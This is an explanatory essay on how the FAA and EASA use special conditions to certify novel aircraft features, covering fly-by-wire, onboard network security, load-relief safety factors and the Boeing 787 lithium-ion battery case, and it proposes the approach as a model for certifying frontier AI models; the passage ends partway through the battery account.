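# Special conditions for novel aircraft designs as a model for certifying frontier AI

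## How aircraft designs are certified, and what happens when the rules do not cover one

A special condition is a binding safety requirement that an aviation authority writes for one aircraft design when its general rules do not adequately cover a novel or unusual feature of that design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) write special conditions during type certification, the process through which they examine and approve a design. The resulting type certificate covers only the design. The factory and each aircraft it builds need their own approvals. Special conditions allow a manufacturer to use new technology before the authority has rewritten its general rules, which is why they interest people who want governments to certify the most capable AI systems.

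### From application to certificate

In the United States, the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, governs aircraft certification. Anyone may apply for a type certificate. For an aircraft, the applicant submits a three-view drawing and whatever basic data it has. The design must generally meet the rules in force on the date of application. An application stays open for five years for transport category aircraft (the category of airliners) and three years for other products, unless the FAA agrees at the outset to a longer period. An applicant that exceeds the time limit must apply again or accept a later set of rules.

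The FAA and the applicant then agree on the certification basis, the full list of requirements that the design must meet. It consists of the general rules, each in a stated version, and any special conditions, exemptions and findings of equivalent safety. FAA staff do this early in the project, following the agency's order *Type Certification* (2005). After the agreement, the FAA does not apply new policy to the project, except to deal with an unsafe condition that it has already required other manufacturers to correct in designs with the same feature. This gives the applicant a fixed target, but the design may not benefit from what the FAA learns during the rest of the project.

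The applicant also writes a certification plan. It describes the design and its intended operation, proposes the certification basis, and explains how the applicant will show that the design meets each requirement. It also lists the test articles and documents, sets out the schedule, and explains how the applicant will keep the aircraft safe after approval. For a complex design, much of this is unknown at the start, so the FAA accepts an incomplete plan with the application but wants it complete before the applicant starts to show compliance. FAA staff may commit to milestones, but not to a fixed date for the certificate.

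Testing follows, and the applicant does most of it. The company must carry out every inspection and test needed to determine compliance, and it must let the FAA conduct any that the agency considers necessary. It must show that the test article matches the drawings, and it may not alter the article between that check and the FAA's own test. The company's pilots fly the flight tests first. The FAA then reviews their results and repeats some of the tests to check the whole package. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026), an overview for the public, divides certification into seven phases, two of them about manufacturing, and describes testing as the most rigorous.

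No authority examines everything. The FAA acknowledges in its order that heavy workloads limit its staff to a small fraction of certification activities. Under a practice called delegation, authorised people inside the applicant company make many of the findings on the FAA's behalf, but the agency always handles special conditions and findings of equivalent safety itself. EASA decides how closely to look by estimating how likely a failure to comply is to go unnoticed and how much harm it could do. The novelty of the design is one factor in that estimate.

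The FAA's order distinguishes between generating data, showing compliance and finding compliance. If a helicopter maker wants to use a part from an older model in a new one, the old test data are still valid, but the maker must argue that they prove compliance for the new model, and the FAA must judge that argument. The applicant also signs a statement that it has complied with all the requirements. If the FAA then finds that the design meets the certification basis and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, the applicant is entitled to the certificate. The FAA can therefore refuse an unsafe design even if it satisfies every listed requirement.

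The holder of a type certificate has duties for as long as the aircraft fly. It must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred, including engine failures, fires caused by a system fault, and flight control malfunctions that interfere with normal control. When a design defect proves to make an aircraft unsafe, the holder must supply the data for an airworthiness directive, which requires operators to correct the fault. The FAA can also reopen many old approvals at once. In 2001 it required manufacturers to re-examine the fuel tanks of large turbine airliners with type certificates going back to 1958, and to develop any design changes needed to meet the ignition-safety rules.

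### The special condition in US law

Section 21.16 of the same regulations gives the FAA the power to write special conditions. The FAA must first find that the existing rules lack "adequate or appropriate safety standards" for a product because of a "novel or unusual design feature". It therefore cannot write a special condition for a new feature that the rules already handle, or to fill a gap in the rules for an ordinary feature.

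Whether a design feature is novel depends on the rules, not on how common it is in the industry. Under the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), staff compare the feature with the state of technology that the rule-writers foresaw when they drafted the rule. A feature that has flown on other aircraft for decades can therefore still be legally novel if nobody has updated the rule.

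A special condition may contain only what is necessary to establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations. FAA staff who propose one must include an evaluation showing that it neither raises nor lowers the standard, and they may not use special conditions to modernise outdated rules. This protects applicants from engineers who want to set new policy through individual projects, and it keeps competitors on roughly equal terms. It also means that where the general rules are too weak, the special condition will be too. Equivalence is a matter of judgement, since a rule about fatigue cracks in metal and a requirement for damage in a carbon-fibre panel have no common unit of measurement.

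Section 11.19 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *What is a special condition?*, defines a special condition as a regulation that applies to a particular aircraft design, so the FAA makes one through a small version of ordinary rulemaking. The FAA office handling the project identifies the novel feature and notifies the policy office responsible for that class of aircraft. If the policy office agrees, the project office drafts the text with the applicant. The draft comes with a justification that must state exactly what is novel, how the existing standard falls short and, where appropriate, why the feature would be unsafe without the new requirement. After legal review, the FAA publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and asks for comments. It then considers the comments, revises the text if necessary and publishes the final version.

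Section 11.38 describes two situations in which the FAA can skip the comment period: when the public has already had the chance to comment on a substantially identical condition, and when waiting would significantly delay delivery of the aircraft. In both cases the agency still invites comments, but only when it issues the final requirement.

FAA staff are to proceed with a special condition even when the applicant offers to meet the proposed requirement voluntarily, so that the certification basis remains an exact record of the rules that applied. The agency can also amend a condition, or add another, when design work or testing produces new technical information.

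A special condition is part of the certification basis of the design the FAA wrote it for, and does not bind other manufacturers. If the certificate holder later adds a derivative model with the same novel feature to the certificate, a separate rule for changed designs extends the condition to that model. The FAA may reuse the text for another company's aircraft with a similar feature, but it does so by issuing a new condition. When the FAA issues similar conditions repeatedly, it may eventually write a general rule. In the 1980s manufacturers began to build the main load-bearing structure of small airplanes from composites, materials such as carbon fibre set in resin, and the FAA covered them with special conditions. In 1993 it added suitable standards to the general rules for small airplanes, after which the special conditions were no longer appropriate.

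### Europe's three triggers

The European counterpart of section 21.16 is point 21.B.75 of the EU's certification rules. It requires EASA to prescribe special conditions when the agency's baseline rules, called certification specifications, do not contain adequate standards for a product. The standards can be inadequate for three reasons: the product has features that are novel or unusual relative to the design practices on which the specifications are based, its intended use is unconventional, or experience with similar products in service or a newly identified hazard has shown that unsafe conditions could develop.

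Only the first of these grounds has an equivalent in section 21.16. EASA could impose a special condition on a conventional airplane solely because its maker intends it for an unconventional use. It could also impose one on an airplane with no new features if accidents to similar types had exposed a danger that the specifications don't cover. EASA's guidance gives volcanic ash as an example of a newly identified hazard, one that reflects new knowledge about the air rather than a new aircraft design.

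The FAA has to handle such cases in other ways. It can refuse a certificate because of an unsafe feature, amend the general rules, or issue an airworthiness directive for aircraft already flying. Under its 2014 procedures, a better understanding of a hazard may also call for a new way of showing compliance with an old rule. None of these is a special condition, and each has drawbacks. For example, a general rule takes longer, and an airworthiness directive comes after the certificate. US law does give the FAA a broader power over surplus military aircraft that somebody wants to certify for civil use. Section 21.27 lets it impose special conditions on them whenever the listed rules would not ensure adequate airworthiness, with no mention of novelty.

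EASA's third trigger is the most important of the differences because it lets EASA change the requirements for the next applicant based on what went wrong on another company's aircraft, without arguing over whether a feature is new. European special conditions, like American ones, must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the general specifications. EASA's staff instructions expressly warn against using individual projects to make the intent of existing specifications stricter.

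### How safe is equivalent?

For failures of aircraft systems, the existing rules define the level of safety numerically. Section 25.1309 of the US rules for transport airplanes, the European specification of the same number, and their accompanying guidance link the severity of a failure to the average probability per flight hour that the authority will tolerate.

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour |
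|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, heavier workload, possibly injuries | At most about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | At most about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | At most about 1 in a billion |

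To set the figure of one in a billion, European and American officials started with accident history. It suggested roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those caused by failures of aircraft systems, or one system-caused accident per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). The officials then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred potential failure conditions that would be catastrophic. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

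Test flights cannot verify that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, because showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of components and the ways in which failures combine. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is well within the limit. But if a single event, such as a leak or a short circuit, can disable both channels once in ten million hours, they are not independent and the true risk is about a hundred times the limit. For this reason the rules also forbid any design in which one failure alone can be catastrophic. These calculations do not work for software errors, because a program does not wear out at a measurable rate, so the authorities rely on the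 rigour of the development process.

Experience in service provides a partial check on the estimates. The probability of a catastrophic failure is too low to measure, but the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns can be measured. A two-engine airliner that loses one engine far from any diversion airport depends on the other. For aircraft approved for such flights, the eCFR text requires manufacturers to report shutdowns across the world fleet, normally every month, and to issue service information to operators that will keep the rate down. The limit is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 50,000, for aircraft approved to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, and half that beyond 180 minutes.

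### One question on both sides of the Atlantic

Most of the argument about a special condition takes place before the public sees any text. In the United States, the FAA records this argument in an issue paper, a document about a certification question on one project. The agency introduced issue papers because its staff had handled such questions in conversation and by letter, and many went unnoticed and unresolved until late in a project.

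Suppose a company wants to build a wing from a material for which the rules have no standard, as was once true of composites for small airplanes. In stage 1, an FAA engineer opens an issue paper that describes the material, identifies which rules assume metal, and explains what they leave out. In stage 2, the FAA adds its position, perhaps that the wing must keep its strength after damage too slight for an inspector to see. In stage 3, the company replies. It might accept the aim but dispute how much damage the FAA wants it to assume. The two sides revise the paper until they agree. The FAA's policy office compares the paper with similar ones from other projects and approves each version before the company receives it.

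Stage 4 is the conclusion. If FAA officials cannot agree, their managers decide, and the applicant can ask for a formal meeting to hear conflicting views. The FAA tries to reach agreement with the applicant but does not need it. Once the policy office approves the conclusion, it is the agency's requirement, and the applicant can reopen the matter only with new information or a new proposal. For a special condition, the wording in the closed paper becomes the basis for the notice in the Federal Register.

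At EASA the same wing would lead to a certification review item, or CRI. Staff follow *CRI and CAI writing and management* (2024), an eight-step internal work instruction. The project manager first confirms that published material does not already settle the question. A structures expert then drafts the item, starting from any earlier text on the subject in a central repository, and coordinates it with colleagues and, where useful, foreign authorities. The manager sends it to the applicant, and the applicant and EASA add their positions in turn. Neither side may later change the applicant's position, or an EASA position that has been answered, so the record shows how the argument developed.

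If the special condition is important, EASA then consults the public for at least three weeks. It treats a condition as unimportant when its effect is very limited or when it resembles one already published for consultation, and staff should consult if in doubt. The manager closes the certification review item (CRI) by signing it, preferably before the applicant starts to demonstrate compliance, and EASA cannot grant the certificate while an applicable CRI is open. Last, the expert considers whether the text has become mature and uncontroversial enough to move into the general specifications. To make that easier, EASA wants special conditions to state an objective and leave out particular design solutions. The work instruction acknowledges that this is difficult, because the wording should not depend on one technology but must be specific enough that nobody can misread it.

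An applicant in Europe can appeal against the certification basis. Members of the public in Europe and the United States can comment on the requirement, but they will rarely know what the authority first asked for or why it settled for something else. EASA publishes only the technical text for consultation, not the exchange of positions between the agency and the applicant. The FAA withholds open issue papers as far as the law allows, and it consults the applicant about removing proprietary information before releasing closed ones.

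### Four instruments that are easy to confuse

A special condition adds a requirement where the rules have a gap, while a means of compliance is the test, analysis or inspection by which the applicant shows that it meets an existing requirement. For the wing, "the structure must keep its strength after undetected damage" would be a special condition, and a load test on a deliberately damaged wing would be a means of compliance. Authorities publish standard means for common cases, and applicants may propose others. The FAA's *Issue Paper Process* (2014), a guidance document of this type, includes the usual notice that it describes an acceptable means but not the only one. EASA keeps means of compliance outside the certification basis and forbids its staff to use them to tighten or relax a requirement, though it acknowledges that they can significantly affect the design.

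An equivalent level of safety, which EASA calls an equivalent safety finding, applies when a design does not meet the letter of an existing rule but has other features that achieve the rule's purpose. In the United States, the public cannot comment beforehand, but the FAA later publishes a memorandum describing those features and explaining its reasoning.

An exemption releases the applicant from a rule. The FAA requires that it benefit the public as a whole, and that it either not adversely affect safety or provide at least the level of safety of the rule. Because the petition goes through public comment, it takes longer than a finding of equivalent safety, which FAA staff may use instead when the applicant can justify it. Some exemptions have a time limit. The FAA's order gives the example of side-facing seats, for which the agency could grant temporary relief while it developed standard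 crash-test methods. EASA's nearest equivalent, the deviation, is stricter about safety and time limits. The design must still meet the essential safety requirements in EU legislation, and the agency rejects simple expiry dates, reasoning that a design that complies on the day of approval cannot stop complying because a date has passed.

These instruments differ in how much the public sees and in who has to act first, so the choice among them matters. Under FAA procedures, a novel design does not need a special condition if existing rules can accommodate it with a new means of compliance. An issue paper is enough, even if the new means would set a national precedent. Much can therefore depend on an early judgement by a few engineers about whether a rule is inadequate or merely hard to apply. For some aircraft the problem is larger than any single feature, and the FAA can then treat the aircraft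 as a special class and assemble a whole set of criteria for it.

### The attraction for AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its abilities come from training on very large amounts of data, not from a detailed specification, and its developer may discover some of them only by testing the finished model or after the public has begun to use it. Legislators cannot write standards for an ability that nobody has anticipated, and a law that tried to cover every possibility would burden models that pose no unusual danger. Special conditions suggest a system in which general rules apply to all models, and a particular model is subject to additional binding requirements when somebody finds that the rules do not cover what it can do. The timing would differ from aviation, because an aircraft manufacturer can describe a novel wing to the authority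 before building it, while an AI developer may have to train a model to learn which conditions it needs.

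## Fly-by-wire controls and onboard networks: conditions repeated from aircraft to aircraft

A special condition applies to one aircraft design, but useful new technology soon appears on others, so the FAA has repeatedly issued some special conditions, with much the same wording, for aircraft from different manufacturers. It has issued them for electronic flight controls since the Airbus A320 of the late 1980s, and for onboard computer networks since the Boeing 787. In 2024 the FAA turned some of the flight-control conditions into general rules and proposed to do the same for network security.

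### What the old rules assumed about the pilot's controls

In a conventional airliner, the pilot moves a wheel and column, and cables or rods carry the movement towards the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far each surface should move. The A320 was the first airliner with a digital fly-by-wire system. Airbus also replaced the wheel and column with a sidestick, a short lever at each pilot's side, and kept it on the A330, A340, A380 and A350.

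Several rules did not fit this arrangement. In its *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350's sidesticks, the FAA explained that its requirements on pilot strength and controllability assumed a wheel and column. It also noted that conventional controls move together, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing, whereas the two sidesticks have no mechanical link, so it may be unclear who has control. In its sidestick conditions, the FAA asks the manufacturer to show that the stick forces suit the expected operating conditions and that either pilot can safely override the other. It also set new figures for the force the controls must withstand, because a pilot can pull a column with both hands but holds a sidestick with one.

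Other rules assumed that the control surfaces directly follow the pilot's movement of the controls. The standard for rolling manoeuvres, which engineers use to calculate loads on the wing, assumed that the ailerons move in proportion to the stick. On the A350 the computers may move the ailerons differently, so the FAA adjusted the manoeuvre to account for the computers' effect.

Fly-by-wire also removes some of the cues a pilot gets by feel. The general rules require an airliner to resist changes of speed, so that the pilot has to push or pull to hold a speed other than the one the aircraft is trimmed for. The A350 does not meet this rule, because it trims itself and keeps to the last commanded flight path until the pilot moves the stick again. The FAA accepted this but added a condition on low-energy awareness, citing past experience with similar aircraft that had given pilots too few cues.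 A related condition, on control surface awareness, covers cases where the computers are using nearly all of a surface's travel while the stick is near its centre, for example to hold the aircraft straight after an engine failure. The pilot then needs a warning that little control remains.

The computers can also block a command that would stall or overstress the aircraft, a function called flight-envelope protection. The FAA had to ensure that this protection still allowed manoeuvres a pilot might need. A 2017 condition allowed the system to limit how hard the pilot can push the nose down, provided the response was still satisfactory. From level flight, the FAA wanted the pilot to be able to reach weightlessness readily, or else to change the flight path quickly enough at operational speeds. The condition did not require manufacturers to install a limiter.

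The FAA repeated these requirements many times. *Special Conditions* (2006) for the A380 covered sidesticks, pilot forces, stability, control surface awareness, envelope protection and several other subjects in a single notice. The FAA issued separate notices for the A350 on many of the same points, and a sidestick condition for two Bombardier business jets. Even the A320 family needed a condition on rolling manoeuvres when Airbus offered it with new wingtips, and the FAA again described the electronic controls as novel or unusual. In 2023 it used the same words about envelope protection on the A321neo XLR, a descendant of the A320, some 35 years after the original entered service. The description was still legally correct because nobody had updated the rule.

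### A safety factor that depends on reliability

One of these repeated conditions, on the interaction of systems and structures, covers aircraft whose computers reduce the loads on the wing, which allows the manufacturer to build a lighter wing. If the computers fail, the loads go back up, and the condition gives a formula for how strong the wing must be in that state.

In January 2016, for example, Cranfield Aerospace applied to add winglets and a load-relief system made by Tamarack to the Cessna 525, a small business jet. Winglets are upturned wingtips that make a wing more efficient but increase the force bending it. The Tamarack system measures the load with an accelerometer and, above a set threshold, moves a small surface near each wingtip to reduce the lift there, so the modification needs less reinforcement. In its *Special Conditions* (2016), the FAA proposed that the modified jet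 be as safe as a similar airplane without load relief.

Structural rules start from the limit load, the highest load expected in service. The structure must normally withstand 1.5 times that load. For conditions in which the load-relief system works, the applicant may count the full load reduction and apply the usual factor of 1.5 to the reduced loads. The applicant must also make two calculations for each failure that is not extremely improbable.

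One covers the moment of failure. The applicant assumes that the aircraft is in level flight, works out the loads that the failure itself causes, and allows for a realistic response by the pilot. The other covers the rest of the flight, during which the aircraft must withstand gusts and manoeuvres without load relief. For this calculation, the factor depends on the probability that the aircraft is in the failed state:

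Q = T × P

P is the probability of the failure per flight hour, and T is the average number of hours the aircraft then spends in the failed state. The reasoning is that the rarer the failed state, the less likely a severe gust is to hit the aircraft during it, and so the less extra strength the wing needs for it.

In the airliner version of the condition, a graph converts Q into a safety factor. The factor is 1.5 if Q is at least one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵), and falls to 1.0 at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Between those points the line is straight on a logarithmic scale, which gives:

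factor = 1.5 + 0.125 × (log₁₀ Q + 5)

Suppose a load-relief system fails once in ten million hours, so P is 10⁻⁷, and the aircraft flies for an average of one more hour afterwards. Q is then also 10⁻⁷, its logarithm is −7, and the factor is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. If the limit load on part of the wing is 100 units with the system working and 120 units without it, that part must carry 150 units in normal operation (100 × 1.5) and 150 units after the failure (120 × 1.25), so it needs no reinforcement.

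The result changes if the failure lasts longer, as it might if nobody noticed it.

| Average time in the failed state | Q | Safety factor | Strength needed for a 120-unit load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 | 150 units |
| 10 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 1.375 | 165 units |
| 100 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 | 180 units |

A manufacturer can therefore save weight either by making the system more reliable or by making sure the crew learns of a failure quickly. But if the remaining factor is below 1.25, the aircraft must warn the crew, who can then slow down or avoid severe weather. In the airliner version, the factor cannot be reduced if the system fails more than once in 1,000 hours. The FAA's proposal for the Cessna also prohibited further flights with a known failure, except under a permit to fly the aircraft to a repair facility.

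The method depends on a good estimate of the failure rate. If the system in the example really failed once in 100,000 hours, the correct factor would be 1.5, and the wing would fall short of the requirement by 30 units. It could still carry 25 per cent more than the limit load with the system off. The error would reduce the safety margin but not eliminate it, so a wrong estimate would do less harm under this requirement than under one that relied on the estimate completely.

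### From special condition to general rule

The criteria go back to FAA guidance of 1983. An advisory committee of regulators and manufacturers later standardised them, and the FAA applied them to airliners through special conditions for more than twenty years. The FAA adapted the airliner text for the Cessna. Small private aircraft operate under different rules from airliners, and for most of them "extremely improbable" means one in 100 million hours, ten times the rate for airliners.

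EASA made the criteria a general rule for large airplanes in December 2005. The FAA did not propose its own rule until December 2022, when it tried to improve on the special conditions with simpler and in places stricter text. Almost all the organisations that commented, including Boeing, Airbus and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities, asked the FAA to stay closer to the European wording. The agency largely accepted this in its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). It agreed that the formulas in its special conditions had provided a satisfactory level of safety and that stricter criteria were unnecessary.

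The FAA nevertheless added some requirements. The applicant must consider each single failure of a system that affects the structure, however improbable it calculates that failure to be. It must also check any load that a system is specifically designed to reduce, even if that load is not on the standard list. The rule, in force since September 2024, also covers control surface awareness, requiring that an airliner be designed to show the crew when a primary control is near its limit. AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024), a trade press article, described the new rules as replacing a slower and more expensive method.

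The FAA's new rule replaced only some of the repeated special conditions. The FAA did not amend the standards for pilot forces or rolling manoeuvres, so these still did not fit sidesticks and electronic ailerons. The new rule also applies only to transport category airplanes. In December 2024, less than three months after it took effect, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) included a condition on systems and structures for the Robinson R66, a light helicopter that Skyryse was modifying. Helicopters have their own rules, which the FAA had not changed.

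### Networks on the Boeing 787

Older airliners kept their electronic systems largely separate from the outside world. The Boeing 787's network allowed connections between the passengers' entertainment and internet systems and the systems used to fly and maintain the aircraft, so a passenger with a laptop might in theory reach equipment that affected safety. The FAA's special conditions required Boeing to prevent this and to protect the aircraft against access from outside.

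The FAA has since issued similar conditions for every new transport airplane and for relevant changes to older ones. *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), the FAA's proposal for a general rule, explains their history. The conditions have generally required applicants to isolate or protect the aircraft from unauthorised access, prevent malicious and accidental changes to the systems needed for safe operation, and establish procedures to maintain that protection in service. Possible routes of attack include maintenance laptops, USB devices, airport wireless links, satellite communications and software that airlines load between flights.

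At first, applicants built their certification plans around positions the FAA set out in issue papers. When RTCA, a body that writes technical standards for aviation, published guidance on aircraft security, manufacturers wanted to use it as their means of compliance instead, and the FAA came to accept it.

The FAA did not issue special conditions for every type of product facing the same threat. For engines and propellers, it wrote issue papers describing how an applicant could show that its controls were secure under existing rules. It also considers the existing rules for small airplanes and helicopters sufficient, whereas EASA wrote security provisions for those aircraft as well.

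By 2014 the FAA had concluded that a single set of standards would be more appropriate for transport airplanes, and it asked its advisory committee for recommendations. The committee's working group, which included EASA, delivered unanimous recommendations in August 2016. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to consider them. EASA published its own proposal in 2019 and adopted general rules in July 2020, using the group's wording directly. The FAA published its proposal in August 2024. *Cybersecurity Takes Step Forward* (Lynch, 2025), a trade-magazine report, calls the FAA's proposal "long-awaited" and describes it as an attempt to catch up with Europe.

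The FAA issued 68 special conditions on cybersecurity from 2013 to 2022, and it estimated that an average one took 170 hours of staff time and cost the agency $13,498. Over the ten years, that comes to about $918,000 and a little more than half of one full-time employee's hours. The estimate leaves out the manufacturers' costs, for which the FAA had no data. The agency's direct cost of repeating the conditions was still small for a programme that covered every new airliner.

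The more serious objection to writing a condition for each project was inconsistency. The FAA warned that criteria could differ from one aircraft to the next and from those of other authorities, which would make certification slower and more complicated. It did not give an example of two aircraft that had received different levels of protection. The FAA also says that the conditions generally contained the same three requirements, which is somewhat reassuring.

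The general rule was still a proposal in July 2026, according to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. A month earlier, Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, noted that the FAA had not yet sent a final version to the White House budget office for approval. Meanwhile, the FAA continued to write special conditions. ARSA (2026), the trade association for repair stations, listed one that the FAA published on 1 June for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757, an airliner that first flew in 1982. The modification connected previously isolated electronics to external networks.

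### Attackers in a system designed for accidents

Onboard networks exposed aircraft to deliberate attack, which most aircraft rules do not address. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is based on the assumption that parts fail by chance, so that two independent components will rarely fail together. An attacker can disable both at the worst moment. There is also no stable rate of attacks per flight hour to use in the calculation, because the danger depends on what attackers know and want. A weakness found on one aircraft may be present on every aircraft with the same software.

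The FAA's proposed rule sets no numerical limit on successful attacks. It requires the applicant to assess the risks from "all intentional unauthorized electronic interactions" that could harm safety and to mitigate them as necessary. The FAA expects the applicant to analyse how severe each attack would be and how likely someone is to exploit the weakness it relies on, but this likelihood is an expert judgement, not a measured failure rate. The proposal excludes physical sabotage, electronic jamming, and attacks that threaten only things like passengers' credit-card details.

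According to GAO, the applicant currently gives the FAA a risk assessment for the special condition, and the agency's engineers review the aircraft's architecture. The applicant must reduce the risks to the FAA's satisfaction and test the protections on a prototype. If some protections depend on the airline, it must run a security programme for the aircraft's network, with procedures for controlling access and responding to incidents, and the FAA monitors the programme. The adequacy of a security measure is harder to predict than the strength of a metal bracket, because a new attack can make the measure inadequate after certification.

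GAO had no reports of a successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronics that control and monitor an aircraft. This is only weak evidence that special conditions work, because few people may have seriously tried such an attack. GAO also found that the FAA's use of special conditions included all the accepted practices for managing cyber risk that GAO checked for, which is better evidence that the process is well designed than that it prevents attacks.

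US law still ties special conditions to the design of the aircraft. The 757's new feature was its connection to outside networks. If Honeywell had proposed no modification, hackers' growing skill would not by itself have justified a special condition. EASA's power to respond to a newly identified hazard is better suited to a threat that changes while the aircraft stays the same. Because some of the danger from frontier AI comes from people who deliberately misuse a model, the network conditions are a closer comparison than the conditions on sidesticks or wings.

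### Tested learning or unfinished rulemaking?

Regulators can test a rule by repeating it as a special condition before applying it to everyone. An authority that regulates a new technology too early may write a standard around the first manufacturer's design. By starting with special conditions, the FAA could see how different companies responded and revise the text for the next project. The A350's low-energy condition, for example, drew on experience with earlier aircraft. In 2024, when the FAA had to choose between its own simplified text and the version manufacturers had used for decades, commenters could cite a long record in support of the older version.

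The dates support a less favourable explanation for much of the delay.

| Step | Systems and structures | Network security |
|---|---|---|
| Committee takes up the subject | 1994 | 2014 |
| EASA adopts a general rule | 2005 | 2020 |
| FAA proposes a general rule | 2022 | 2024 |
| FAA adopts a general rule | 2024 | Not by July 2026 |

EASA worked from the same committees' recommendations, so the FAA could probably have acted much sooner. On network security, the FAA said its proposal would apply the same substantive requirements as the existing special conditions, through the same methods of compliance. Chemical Facility Security News considered the June 2026 condition for the 757 narrower than the proposal, but even if so, the broader text had been available since 2024 and the recommendations behind it since 2016. The FAA learned something about how to write the requirement from the early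 repetitions, but it seems to have issued the later ones mostly because its rulemaking was behind.

This backlog probably did little harm to safety for features that had special conditions, because each new design still had to meet a binding requirement. It did more harm for hazards that special conditions could not cover. The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety also dealt with latent failures, which are faults that stay hidden until another fault occurs. The previous standards, which dated from 1970, allowed the FAA to certify an airliner on which a latent failure and one further failure could cause a catastrophe. The agency acknowledged that weak standards for such failures had contributed to accidents and incidents. Many of the systems concerned were conventional, so the FAA had no novel feature to justify a special condition. A working group recommended consistent criteria in 2010, and EASA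 adopted them in January 2020. Many manufacturers already did suitable inspections voluntarily, but the FAA did not require them until the 2024 rule.

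## The Boeing 787 battery: a special condition that did not prevent the failure

The FAA wrote several sets of special conditions for the Boeing 787. One set, 25-359-SC, covered the plane's lithium-ion batteries and prohibited uncontrolled overheating. In January 2013, 16 months after Boeing delivered the first 787, two of these batteries overheated uncontrollably within nine days, and aviation authorities around the world grounded the aircraft.

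### What the old battery rules left out

A lithium-ion cell contains two coated metal foils, a thin plastic separator between them, and a liquid electrolyte. If the separator fails and the foils touch, current flows between them inside the cell. This internal short circuit heats the cell. Above a certain temperature, the cell enters thermal runaway, in which its own chemical reactions release heat faster than the heat can escape. The rising pressure bursts a safety disc, the cell vents gas and electrolyte, and the heat may push neighbouring cells into thermal runaway.

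The FAA carried over its general rules for airliner batteries from an older code in 1965. It added requirements for nickel-cadmium batteries in 1977 and 1978, after their growing use in small airplanes had led to fires. None of these rules dealt adequately with lithium-ion batteries. In a 2007 notice, the FAA listed three problems that other users, from telephone makers to the electric-car industry, had already encountered. Overcharging can form unstable metallic lithium, which may ignite. Discharging a cell too far can permanently reduce its capacity without the crew noticing. The electrolyte can also burn, and the FAA had never applied its fire rules for flammable fluids to batteries because the electrolyte in older aircraft batteries was not flammable.

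The FAA wrote nine conditions. Condition 1 required safe cell temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and during any failure of the charging or monitoring system that Boeing could not show to be extremely remote. Condition 2 required the design to "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Condition 3 required that no explosive or toxic gases accumulate in hazardous quantities anywhere in the airplane. Condition 4 applied the rules for flammable fluids, and condition 5 protected nearby structure and equipment from corrosive leaks. Condition 6 required Boeing to prevent hazardous effects from the most heat that a short circuit of the battery "or of its individual cells" could generate.

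The other three conditions covered charging, crew warnings and maintenance. Boeing had to control the charging rate automatically, with a sensor that would warn of overheating or battery failure and a way to disconnect the charger. If safe operation depended on a battery, the aircraft had to warn the crew when its charge was too low for departure. The maintenance instructions had to include regular capacity checks and procedures for storing spares.

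The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, commented on the draft, asking that the design keep battery gases out of the cabin and that the crew have a way to put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that condition 3 already limited the gases and that the conditions as a whole were intended to prevent fires, and it issued the text unchanged.

### How Boeing showed compliance

The fullest account of what happened next is *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report on the first of the two failures by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency. Boeing had hired the French company Thales to design part of the electrical system, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa, a Japanese manufacturer, to develop and build the batteries. Each battery weighed 28 kilograms and had eight cells in an aluminium case. The 787 carried two, a main battery near the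 front and another further back to start the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity on the ground.

Boeing's safety assessment identified two battery hazards: venting with fire, which would be catastrophic, and venting without fire, which would be hazardous. Boeing concluded that overcharging was the only known failure that could cause a fire, so it required protection that would make overcharging extremely improbable. It listed an internal short circuit among the failures that could make a cell vent without fire.

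That classification relied heavily on one test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a fully charged cell in a preproduction battery to create a short circuit. The cell heated up and vented smoke. The neighbouring cells became warmer but did not vent. From this test and experience with similar industrial cells, Boeing concluded that the damage from a short circuit would stay within one cell and that the aircraft's ventilation could deal with the smoke. The three companies said they had run other nail tests on whole batteries, but they had no documentation for the NTSB to review.

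The tests that counted towards certification included external short circuits, 25 hours of overcharging and a complete discharge. GS Yuasa ran them at 70°C, the battery's maximum operating temperature. None of them drove a cell into thermal runaway, so they did not test how runaway in one cell would affect the other seven.

Boeing also needed to estimate how often a cell would vent. GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. It statistically estimated a failure rate from this record, and Boeing arrived at a rate of about one venting event in 10 million flight hours.

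If each of the 14,000 industrial cells had run for about two years without failing, the record would have supported Boeing's figure for an eight-cell battery with 95 per cent confidence, but only if aircraft cells failed at the same rate as industrial ones. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing how the two kinds of cell would be used and in what conditions. Industrial cells do not go through the altitude changes that an aircraft battery does on every flight.

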